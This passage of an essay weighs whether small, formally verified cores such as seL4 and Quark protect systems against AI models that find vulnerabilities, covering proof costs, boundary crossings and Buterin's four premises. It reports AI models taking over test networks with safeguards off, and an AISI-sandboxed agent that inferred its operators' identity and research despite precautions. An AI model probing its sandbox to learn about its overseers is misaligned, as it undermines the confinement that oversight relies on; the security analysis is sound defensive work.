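The rule is much too rough for budgeting. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the square relationship held within each of six projects, but the multiplier differed widely between them. The pattern was clear only after the researchers excluded definitions that appeared in a lemma but played no part in its proof. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50. Proofs about software were the best represented among those 50, which is reassuring for this purpose.

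Comparing whole systems gives similar results. The blog post lists 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of proof for seL4. Scaling from those figures, the square rule predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, a verified hypervisor with 1,700 lines of specification, and the actual proof has 24,000. But for CertiKOS, a verified kernel with 1,400 lines of specification, the rule predicts about 13,000, and the actual proof has 95,000.

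The post also warns against comparing proofs by the size of the code. A sorting function is easy to verify if the specification requires only a sorted list of the right length. Proving that the same code also keeps every original number, including duplicates, takes more work. A short proof may therefore reflect a better method or a weaker specification.

A designer can't always split a core, either. In seL4, nearly every function depends on nearly every other, and much of the effort went into conditions the whole kernel has to preserve. The post jokingly defines a microkernel as what is left once all the easy parts are gone. Splitting code into modules is more likely to save effort in the drivers and other services around the kernel.

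### The cost of crossing

When the edge sends a request to the core, the processor has to switch to the core, run its checks and switch back. If each crossing takes one microsecond and the edge makes 100,000 requests a second, the crossings use a tenth of one processor's time. If the edge sends ten requests at a time and a crossing still takes a microsecond, they use only a hundredth. But batching adds delay, because at this rate the first request in each batch waits about 90 microseconds for the other nine.

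Slow boundary crossings gave microkernels a poor reputation in the early 1990s. Heiser and Elphinstone recall arguments that slow communication between processes might be inherent in the design. Liedtke then made this communication about ten times faster in his L4 kernel, and a modified Linux ran on L4 with an overhead of only a few percent.

Today the time needed to cross a boundary between processes depends heavily on the kernel. In his 2025 talk, Heiser cites measurements from an Intel processor, where a call from one process to another and back took 986 clock cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. The hardware alone needs 790 of these cycles, so seL4 adds only 196. On a 3 GHz processor, 100,000 such calls a second would use about 3% of the processor's time with seL4 and 27% with Zircon.

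Verification can slow crossings a little. On an older Arm processor, seL4's fastest path for sending a message originally took 224 cycles. Work on the proof then uncovered mistakes in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259. Later improvements brought the verified version down to 227, while the best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but small speed gains didn't always justify another proof.

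More boundary crossings don't necessarily make a system slower. In LionsOS, a network packet passes through several small components, so the processor switches between processes about ten times per packet, compared with twice in Linux. Heiser's group tested both systems on the same board with a program that sent every packet back. LionsOS needed less processing per byte, by factors of 1.8 to 3.5 at the points marked on his graph, and responded roughly three to ten times faster.

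Heiser says this is because LionsOS executes less code. The shared part of its network system has fewer than 1,000 lines, while Linux's has about a million. LionsOS's developers made the comparison, and it favours a system built for one fixed job over one that has to support almost any job. Still, it shows that designers can use many boundaries without making a system too slow if the components between them are simple enough.

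### Flaws in the interface

A function inside a program usually trusts the function that calls it. If a designer puts a boundary between the two, each side has to treat the other's data as a possible attack, which code written before the split rarely does.

Untrusted code can also attack a protected program through the answers it returns. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) studies applications that a lower layer protects from a hostile operating system. The operating system can't read such an application's memory, but the application still requests services from it and relies on the answers. For example, when the application requests a new block of memory, the operating system can return the address of the application's own stack, which records what code to run next. If the application then reads a file into that block, it overwrites its own stack, and whoever supplied the file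 can take control of the application.

The invoice company could have a similar problem if its core stores the list of approved accounts through a file server at the edge. A hijacked server could add the fraudster's account, so the core should sign the list and check the signature whenever it reads the list back. A signature alone doesn't stop the server from returning an old list. If the company removed a supplier last month after thieves took over the supplier's bank account, the server could return the list from two months ago, which still has a valid signature. So the core also has to put a version number in each list and remember the latest one itself.

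Shared memory allows the kind of race that Sandlock's supervisor had to avoid. If the core checks a payment order in memory that the tool can still write to, the tool can change the amount from €950 to €95,000 before the core rereads the order to sign it.

As in Sandlock, the remedy is to copy the data once and use only the copy. Copying takes time, so fast systems try to avoid it. LionsOS normally passes packets through shared memory without copying them, but it has a 79-line component that designers can add where security requires a copy. A proof about code that reads shared memory also has to allow for the contents changing between any two reads, because an attacker can change them.

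These flaws are common in software that was divided into parts after it was written. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre et al., 2023) describes a fuzzer that corrupts the data passing between two parts of a program, as a hijacked part could. The fuzzer found 629 vulnerabilities across 25 popular applications and 36 interfaces where a designer might plausibly draw a boundary. In one demonstration, the researchers extracted secret keys from an isolated part of the cryptographic library OpenSSL.

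Interfaces with more functions did not tend to have more flaws, so counting functions is a poor way to choose a boundary. Developers could not always fix a flaw by adding a simple check. Programmers did not design most of these interfaces to withstand attack, so the study is better evidence about dividing old programs than about interfaces designed for security from the start. Still, a company that puts an existing library in a sandbox should expect to rewrite some of the code that interacts with it.

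### The Quark browser

Quark, a research browser from 2012, has a very small core for the software it controls. *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, by Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, describes how each tab runs in its own sandbox with a copy of WebKit, a browser engine of about 969,000 lines. To use the network, the screen or stored cookies, a tab must send a message to Quark's kernel, an ordinary program of 859 lines written in the proof assistant Coq.

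Suppose the user opens a tab for google.com. The kernel will open a connection to mail.google.com for that tab, but not one to a bank. The tab can still request the bank's public pages, but the kernel fetches them without cookies, the small files that identify a logged-in user to a website. A hijacked Google tab therefore can't act as the user at the bank.

Jang and colleagues proved, among other things, that no tab can affect how the kernel responds to another tab and that a tab can access cookies only for its own domain. They didn't have to prove anything about WebKit, because they assumed an attacker might control it completely. The guarantees still depend on the operating system, its sandbox, and the compiler and runtime for the kernel's code. The proofs came to 4,383 lines, and the whole browser took about 6 person-months.

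They also proved that the address bar always shows the current tab's domain. To make this possible, they split the user interface between an untrusted process, which draws the web pages, and the kernel, which writes the domain on the screen as plain text. The kernel never reads anything from the drawing process, so a hijacked drawing process can't send it a malicious message.

The invoice company could divide its matching stage in a similar way. Comparing invoice descriptions with purchase records is complicated and can stay at the edge. The core would hold only a short list, entered by the purchasing staff, of the supplier and maximum amount for each open purchase, and would reject any order above the maximum. A hijacked tool could still pay for goods that never arrived, but the core's new rule would be short and easy to specify.

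Quark's boundary leaves some attacks possible because all the frames in a tab share the tab's rights. A web page often contains frames from other sites, such as advertisements. If a hostile advertisement takes over the tab, it can steal the cookies of the page around it and send them out by writing them into the address of a public page and requesting that page through the kernel. Jang and colleagues suggest treating each frame as a separate compartment, which would require a more complex kernel.

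Such a small kernel can't enforce some of the usual browser rules. For example, a page may display an image from another site, but its scripts may not read some kinds of data from that site. The kernel can't enforce this distinction because it depends on what WebKit does with the data after receiving it. Quark's strict rules also break pages that combine logged-in content from several sites and forbid messages between tabs.

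Quark took on average 24% longer than plain WebKit to load ten popular websites (range 5% to 42%). The first version was far slower. One important improvement was to check a connection once, when the kernel opens it, and then let the tab use it directly. Like batching, this reduces crossings, and it is safe because the tab can't redirect the connection to another computer.

### The HACMS helicopter

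The US defence research agency DARPA faced a different problem in its High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It wanted to protect vehicles that depended on existing and proprietary software, which nobody was going to rewrite or verify. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

Klein and colleagues describe how the engineers divided the helicopter's mission computer into components running on seL4. The engineers kept critical parts, such as flight planning, apart from untrusted software and from likely routes of attack, such as outside communication. This let them concentrate formal analysis and careful programming on those routes. They put existing software in Linux virtual machines with so few rights that the machines could not damage the rest of the system even if they behaved maliciously.

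DARPA then had a team of professional attackers test the result. The same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. This time they started with full control of a Linux virtual machine, as if they had already broken in. They could not escape from it or disrupt the system, and the helicopter completed successful test flights with seL4.

Klein and colleagues, who include developers of seL4, add that such a test doesn't prove security. A failed attack shows only that one team didn't find a way out in the time it had. But starting the attackers inside the virtual machine was a good choice, because it tested the boundary itself instead of the old software's ability to keep intruders out.

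Putting a boundary around a whole operating system takes comparatively little work, since the software inside can stay as it is. But the boundary does not protect the programs inside it from each other. If two programs run in one Linux virtual machine, an attacker who takes over its kernel gets the data of both.

Some developers of AI agents have made a similar choice. Pirch and colleagues describe "wrapper" products, which run an existing agent inside a secured environment because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone. They also describe agents whose code is deliberately small. A small codebase may make an agent easier to review, but it doesn't create a boundary between the access checks and the code that reads hostile messages.

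### LionsOS and its drivers

LionsOS has much finer boundaries than the helicopter, with each driver and service in its own process. Each driver is small because it only translates between one device and a standard interface. Other components share the device among programs and control how much each program may send. According to Heiser, a second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver.

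Such small components suit automatic provers, which need much less human work than the method used for seL4 but can't handle specifications as complex as seL4's. Because seL4 enforces the interfaces between components, developers can verify each one separately. Heiser's group has verified a fast Ethernet driver this way. The group has not yet shown how to combine many such proofs into a guarantee about the whole system, and Heiser calls this a challenge.

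Rewriting every driver would take too long, so LionsOS can also run old Linux drivers in virtual machines. A device with such a driver still depends on all the Linux code in its virtual machine, so Heiser advises against using one for safety-critical devices. A virtual machine can be good enough for the payment terminal's screen if a failure only interrupts sales. A brake controller would need a new driver, because the brakes could still fail even if a faulty driver were isolated from the radio.

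### When the core has to change

The figures for seL4's first proof don't include keeping it up to date. Whenever developers change the kernel, they have to repair every proof that the change affects. A local optimisation that took about a day to program took one person two or three days to verify. The fast path for messages took about five person-months. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put the work of changing seL4's mechanism for remote calls at 17% of the proof effort.

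This problem extends well beyond seL4. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people who verify software in industry and academia, found that maintaining proofs as software changes is a major barrier with no mature solution.

seL4 shows that upkeep is possible with enough skilled people. Its proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to over 600,000 by 2017 and well over a million by 2026. A server checks them after each change and identifies the parts that no longer work. In the period that the 2014 account covers, the developers tested changes in a separate version and moved them into the main one only after consulting the verification team. This discipline makes the core slower to change, which is inconvenient for anyone waiting for a new feature.

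Designers can avoid many repairs by keeping whatever changes often out of the core's code. Because seL4 leaves policy to other software, a company can reconfigure its system without a new proof of the kernel. Similarly, if the invoice company's developers prove that the core never signs an order above *limit*, for every value of *limit*, the company can raise its payment limit from €10,000 to €12,000 without changing the proof. It still needs to control who may change the limit.

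Developers will face constant pressure to add features to the core. A function inside the core can use everything else there without crossing the boundary, so adding one often looks like the quickest solution. Under the square rule, however, adding a feature of size 1 to a core of size 10 raises the verification work from 100 units to 121. As a separate module, the feature would take 1 unit plus the work of verifying its interface. A core can also grow through exceptions to its policy. To load popular websites faster, Quark's developers had to add lists of extra domains by hand, including the domain from which Facebook loads much of its data.

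But leaving out every feature causes problems too. seL4 provides so little by itself that building a good system on it takes rare expertise. Heiser reports that most successful deployments came from close work with its creators or from companies that hired several graduates of his university. In his 2025 talk, he also admits that his own group contributed some poor designs. Other developers will make mistakes in the services that a minimal core leaves to them, and some of those services will turn out to belong to the core. LionsOS is meant to solve this with ready-made components outside the kernel, so that the kernel doesn't have to grow.

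### What cheaper proofs would change

If AI greatly reduces the effort of writing proofs, developers could verify a larger core or prove more about a small one. The square rule is a reason to be cautious about a larger core. Suppose AI cuts the effort for every proof to a hundredth. The effort once needed to verify one core of size 10 could then verify either one core of size 100, since 100² is 100 times 10², or 100 separate components of size 10, with a total size of 1,000. Developers could therefore verify much more in total by working on many small, separate components than on one large, connected core.

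Nobody knows whether the square rule will hold for proofs written by AI. Matichuk and colleagues studied proofs that people wrote with a proof assistant. The blog post calls the rule intuitive but not guaranteed even for conventional automatic provers. AI provers may also fail completely on the hardest parts. One prover handled half the theorems in the proof of the seL4 kernel, which is enough to save a kernel's developers work but not yet enough to replace them.

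A larger core also has a longer specification, and people have to judge whether all of it describes what they want. For seL4's functions, specification length grew in proportion to code length, so a core ten times as large might need a specification ten times as long. Klein and colleagues recommend proving short, general properties of a long specification, such as integrity. This makes the specification easier to judge, but only for the properties that somebody thought to state.

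Extending the proofs about an existing core often takes less work than the original proof. The seL4 team proved integrity in 7.4 person-months because it could work with the specification instead of the C code. Confidentiality, integrity and the machine-code proof together took about 6 person-years, compared with 11 for functional correctness. The proofs of both seL4 and the Nitro engine still have gaps. Closing them would strengthen systems that people already use, and seems a better first use of easily produced proofs than moving a file system or a web browser into the core.

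The case for enlarging the core to include a function is strongest when the function could cause serious harm if left outside it and has a short specification. Examples are the core's list of maximum payments and the filter that keeps a touchscreen driver from replacing a phone's firmware. A designer should also keep two functions together if the interface between them would be as complicated as the functions themselves, because separating them would add crossings and places for mistakes but save little or no proof work.

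Developers can also use AI for upkeep. If a model can repair a broken proof overnight, a team no longer has to choose between shipping a security fix and keeping its theorem valid. But the survey's respondents had mixed views of automation, because it saved effort but gave them less control over the details of a proof. Cheap repairs could also weaken the habit of keeping features out. When each new feature takes months of proof work, its supporters have to make a good case for it. Once a proof costs a few dollars, designers will need another reason to refuse a feature, such as the length of the specification that people still have to read.

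## Whether the split protects against AI that finds vulnerabilities

AI models that write proofs can also find flaws, and they became very good at it during 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them rated high or critical, according to *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed more than 90%. In November, OpenAI said that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*,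 2026). These figures come from companies that sell the models, but a British government trial also found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments (iTnews, *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can take over a whole simulated network by itself. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first to take over a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network with no planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help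 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but still none of the "Elite" ones.

### Attempts on a verified core

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to break seL4, the Nitro Isolation Engine or a similar core with these models. The closest case is the search of lean-zip in April, in which a Claude agent found errors only in code without a proof.

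The lack of published results is weak evidence, because a team that tried and failed would have little to publish and a criminal who succeeded would keep quiet. But seL4's code and proofs are public, so anyone could test this by giving a model control of one process on the Sabre Lite board and asking it to read another process's memory. If the model succeeded, its method would show which of the proof's assumptions was false.

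Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would be a natural sponsor. It helped review the security of AISI's test network, and Proofcraft (2026) credits it with supporting the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm.

### Buterin's four premises

Buterin presents his view as a forecast, but it rests on four premises:

1. People can prove a small core correct.
2. The proof holds however capable the attacker is.
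3. A hijacked edge program can't exceed its permissions.
4. People can put what matters most to them under the core's protection.

If all four are true, an attacker with a better bug-finder can take over more edge programs but still can't reach what matters most, so better bug-finding doesn't necessarily favour attackers.

Buterin goes further. He expects the present difficulties to be temporary and defenders to end up better off than before AI. Otherwise, he thinks, security will have to come from economies of scale and from hunting potential attackers worldwide, which he considers a bleak prospect for anyone who wants a free and decentralised internet.

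### Proving the core

The seL4 proofs show that people can verify a kernel, but a kernel is only part of a core. The invoice company also depends on its payment rules, its list of approved accounts, the screen where a clerk approves them, and the hardware. Nobody has published a proof that covers all of this on an ordinary computer, and even seL4's proofs apply only when it runs on a single processor core.

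Buterin can reply that the unfinished work may still be possible, and that AI is making proofs easier to produce. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, although machine-written proofs may be much wordier than human ones. A core needs more than selected security properties, but the labour of writing proofs, at least, seems to be becoming less of an obstacle.

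A small core can also help before anyone has proved it correct, as the study of Linux flaws suggested.

### Capable attackers

A theorem about all possible inputs covers those that only a brilliant attacker would think of, so to that extent the second premise is true. But a proof also relies on a model of what the attacker can see and do, and a clever attacker will look for attacks that the model leaves out.

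Buterin takes an example from a 2004 critique of cryptography by Menezes and Koblitz. In 1979, Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme in which the sender squares the message and takes the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from these remainders can also split *n* into its prime factors, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Ronald Rivest then noticed that the method in the proof could be used to attack the scheme.

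Suppose *n* is 77 and an attacker can trick the key's owner into decrypting one message. He chooses 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 give the remainder 23 when squared: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so he has found the factors, 7 and 11, and can now read every message. The answer 32 would also work, but after 10 or 67 he would have to try again with another number. Rabin's theorem was true, but it didn't cover attackers who could get messages decrypted.

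Attackers have similar opportunities in hardware. To hide a secret bit *s* from someone who measures a chip's power use, designers can instead store a random bit *a* and a second bit *b*, which equals *a* if *s* is 0 and differs if *s* is 1. Each bit alone looks random, so a proof can show that an attacker who reads any one wire learns nothing. But if the same wire carries *a* and then *b*, its value changes exactly when *s* is 1. The change affects the chip's power use, so an attacker can learn the secret from that one wire. Buterin says that models of attackers often leave out leaks caused by such changes.

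Proofs about cryptography also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI is getting better at mathematics. According to a late 2026 iTnews headline, Anthropic said a mathematical find raised questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

Despite these examples, a proved kernel leaves an attacker much less to search. He can look for a mistake anywhere in an ordinary kernel's millions of lines of code, but against a proved kernel he has to make one of the listed assumptions fail or find something that the specification left out. Defenders can test the same list with the same AI models. The premise is therefore sound as a claim about the attacker's intelligence, but it doesn't cover forms of access that the proof leaves out.

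### Staying inside the sandbox

Hijacked programs on today's computers sometimes exceed their permissions. Engadget's *Security researchers, aided by Anthropic's Mythos, claim to have breached macOS* describes an attack that takes control of a Mac by corrupting its kernel's memory. Mythos Preview quickly found the bugs, but people still had to help design the attack. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox puts each website in its own sandbox, and attackers try to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox.

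Neither example involves a verified kernel, so Buterin could count both as arguments for building one. But verification wouldn't prevent mistakes in the permissions. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its test network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A security company helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Yet a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Other organisations will surely make such mistakes too, since experts made one in a small network built for testing.

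The test provides less evidence about isolation by a hypervisor, because AISI turned off the network defence that most resembled a core. This was virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that uses a hypervisor to protect secrets such as passwords from the rest of the system. AISI turned it off because it worked badly inside the test's virtual machines. The models' goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and it is unknown whether they would have succeeded with this protection on.

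A sandboxed program can also learn more than its designers expected without breaking any rule. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. According to AISI, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though staff had taken precautions against this.

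### Protecting what matters most

The fourth premise works well for signing keys and payments, because a program can use them by sending the core a short request. It works badly for private letters, because software that has to read and send messages can also leak them, as the mail program showed.

A core can still protect such data from destruction. It could keep old copies of every letter and photo and prevent edge programs from deleting them. A hijacked mail program could still wreck the mailbox, but the user could restore it. Secrecy is harder to protect because a letter can't be made secret again once an attacker has read it.

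This premise also conflicts with the first one, because every extra rule makes the core harder to prove correct. The invoice company's rules are short, but nobody could write a list that short covering everything a person wants to keep private.

Buterin accepts that some people will ignore the core. He says they will be free to trust their money and data to sloppy software that may lose both.

Engineers could settle much of the argument by proving a whole core correct, which would show that it can be done, and by having the best AI models attack the sandbox and test the proof's assumptions. These tests can't establish what people will keep on their machines, which permissions they will grant, or whether they will turn off a protection that annoys them. Surveys and field trials could measure these habits, but the results would differ between banks and households and could change when a new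 app becomes popular.

### Finding every flaw

A rough formula helps to compare the split with its rivals. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender has already found and fixed a share *d* of them. If the two searches are independent, the average number of flaws the attacker can use is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

With 1,000 flaws, *a* = 10% and *d* = 99%, the result is one flaw, which may be all an attacker needs. The split doesn't lower this number at the edge, but it reduces the harm each flaw can do. In the core, a proof reduces *N* to zero for the attacks that the theorem excludes.

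Mozilla, which develops Firefox, wants to raise *d* to 100%. It argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla says that until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one bug that automated tools had missed. Once a machine can find everything an expert can, defenders can find those bugs too, with much less expert work. Mozilla hasn't seen the model find any bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue as long as people can understand the code, but warns that AI-written code may become too complicated for that.

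It is hard to know when the last flaw is gone. Earlier in 2026, a search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. Mythos Preview then found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities in the same browser, though Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search. Even so, one model's failure to find more flaws is poor evidence that the next model will also find none.

Finding a flaw also doesn't help until someone fixes it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to its own count, quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, and finders usually keep a flaw private for up to 90 days to allow time for a fix. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, nevertheless calls the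 data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

Buterin quotes Mozilla in support of his optimism, although he notes that its post never mentions formal verification. The two approaches complement each other, because finding and fixing flaws makes it less likely that an attacker takes over an edge program, and the core limits the damage if one does. Buterin and Mozilla differ on whether searching for flaws can ever make the core itself safe enough.

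### Outspending the attacker

Buterin also quotes, and rejects, the view that defenders have to spend more on AI than attackers do. It comes from *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a blog post of 14 April 2026. The post starts from AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, in which the model took over the weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, at about $12,500 per attempt. Models kept making progress as AISI raised their budgets. The post concludes that defenders must spend more on finding ways in than attackers will, and that the amount depends on what a successful attack is worth, even if AI gets cheaper. This resembles "proof of work", in which cryptocurrency miners compete by doing more computation. The post also argues that open-source software has an advantage, because many companies can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities.

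The programmer antirez replies that the analogy to mining is wrong. A miner who keeps computing will eventually succeed, but a model that keeps searching the same code eventually stops producing new ideas. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that depends on combining three things: a missing check, a number that overflows, and a branch that the program should never take. When he tried a weak model, it reported some of these pieces but failed to connect them. He expects better models and earlier access to them to decide the contest.

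If antirez is right, a defender who searches first with the attacker's own model and fixes everything it finds leaves little for the attacker to discover. The two searches are not independent in that case, so the formula overestimates the danger. The length of the defender's head start matters a lot. In July 2026, AISI found that the cyber skills of two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI cautioned that this gap may not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that try to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But users can remove the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers.

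Both views conflict with the split only in the core, where no one can find a flaw that a valid proof has excluded, however large their budget or good their model. At the edge, either view could be right, and a company would be wise to search its software before attackers do. It could also spend part of its search budget checking the core's unproved assumptions.

### Proving far more than the core

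Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* draws the opposite lesson from Firefox. Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months together, and Galois, which works on formal verification, says this "should terrify you". Attackers need only one flaw, so Galois expects defenders to lose any race to find flaws. It describes a proof as the last patch a system needs, and wants AI to make proofs easy enough to produce that developers can rule out whole classes of flaws before anyone uses the software.

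Galois proposes proving properties such as memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries, which a core usually handles. So in the short run, its plan is much the same as Buterin's. In the longer run, Galois wants guarantees that extend across programming languages, frameworks and infrastructure, and the 123 libraries are a step in that direction.

Edge software would still need a sandbox even if people could prove most of it correct. Hostile programs won't come with valid proofs of good behaviour, and a program without memory errors can still pay a forged invoice. The promise that proven software will need no more patches is also too strong, because lean-zip needed a fix in Lean's runtime despite its theorems. Proofs at the edge would add to the sandbox's protection, and developers could start with the code that reads files from strangers.

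### Memory-safe languages first

The case for starting with memory-safe languages is that they prevent a very common class of flaws without requiring a specification or a proof. The compiler checks every program, so ordinary developers benefit at the edge as well as in the core. This lowers *N* in the formula. The attack on macOS relied on memory corruption, which these languages are meant to prevent.

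Mozilla, an early user of Rust, describes two limits to relying on it. Mozilla can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, and Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw. AI may make rewriting much less work, but that would remove only the first limit.

This approach conflicts with the split only when a team has the resources for just one of them. Suppose the invoice company has to choose between rewriting its attachment reader in Rust and moving its signing key into a core. The rewrite would make it harder for a crafted file to take over the tool. But an attacker who got in through another flaw could still sign any payment, because the key would be on the same machine with no core to guard it. The company should move the key first, then rewrite the reader.
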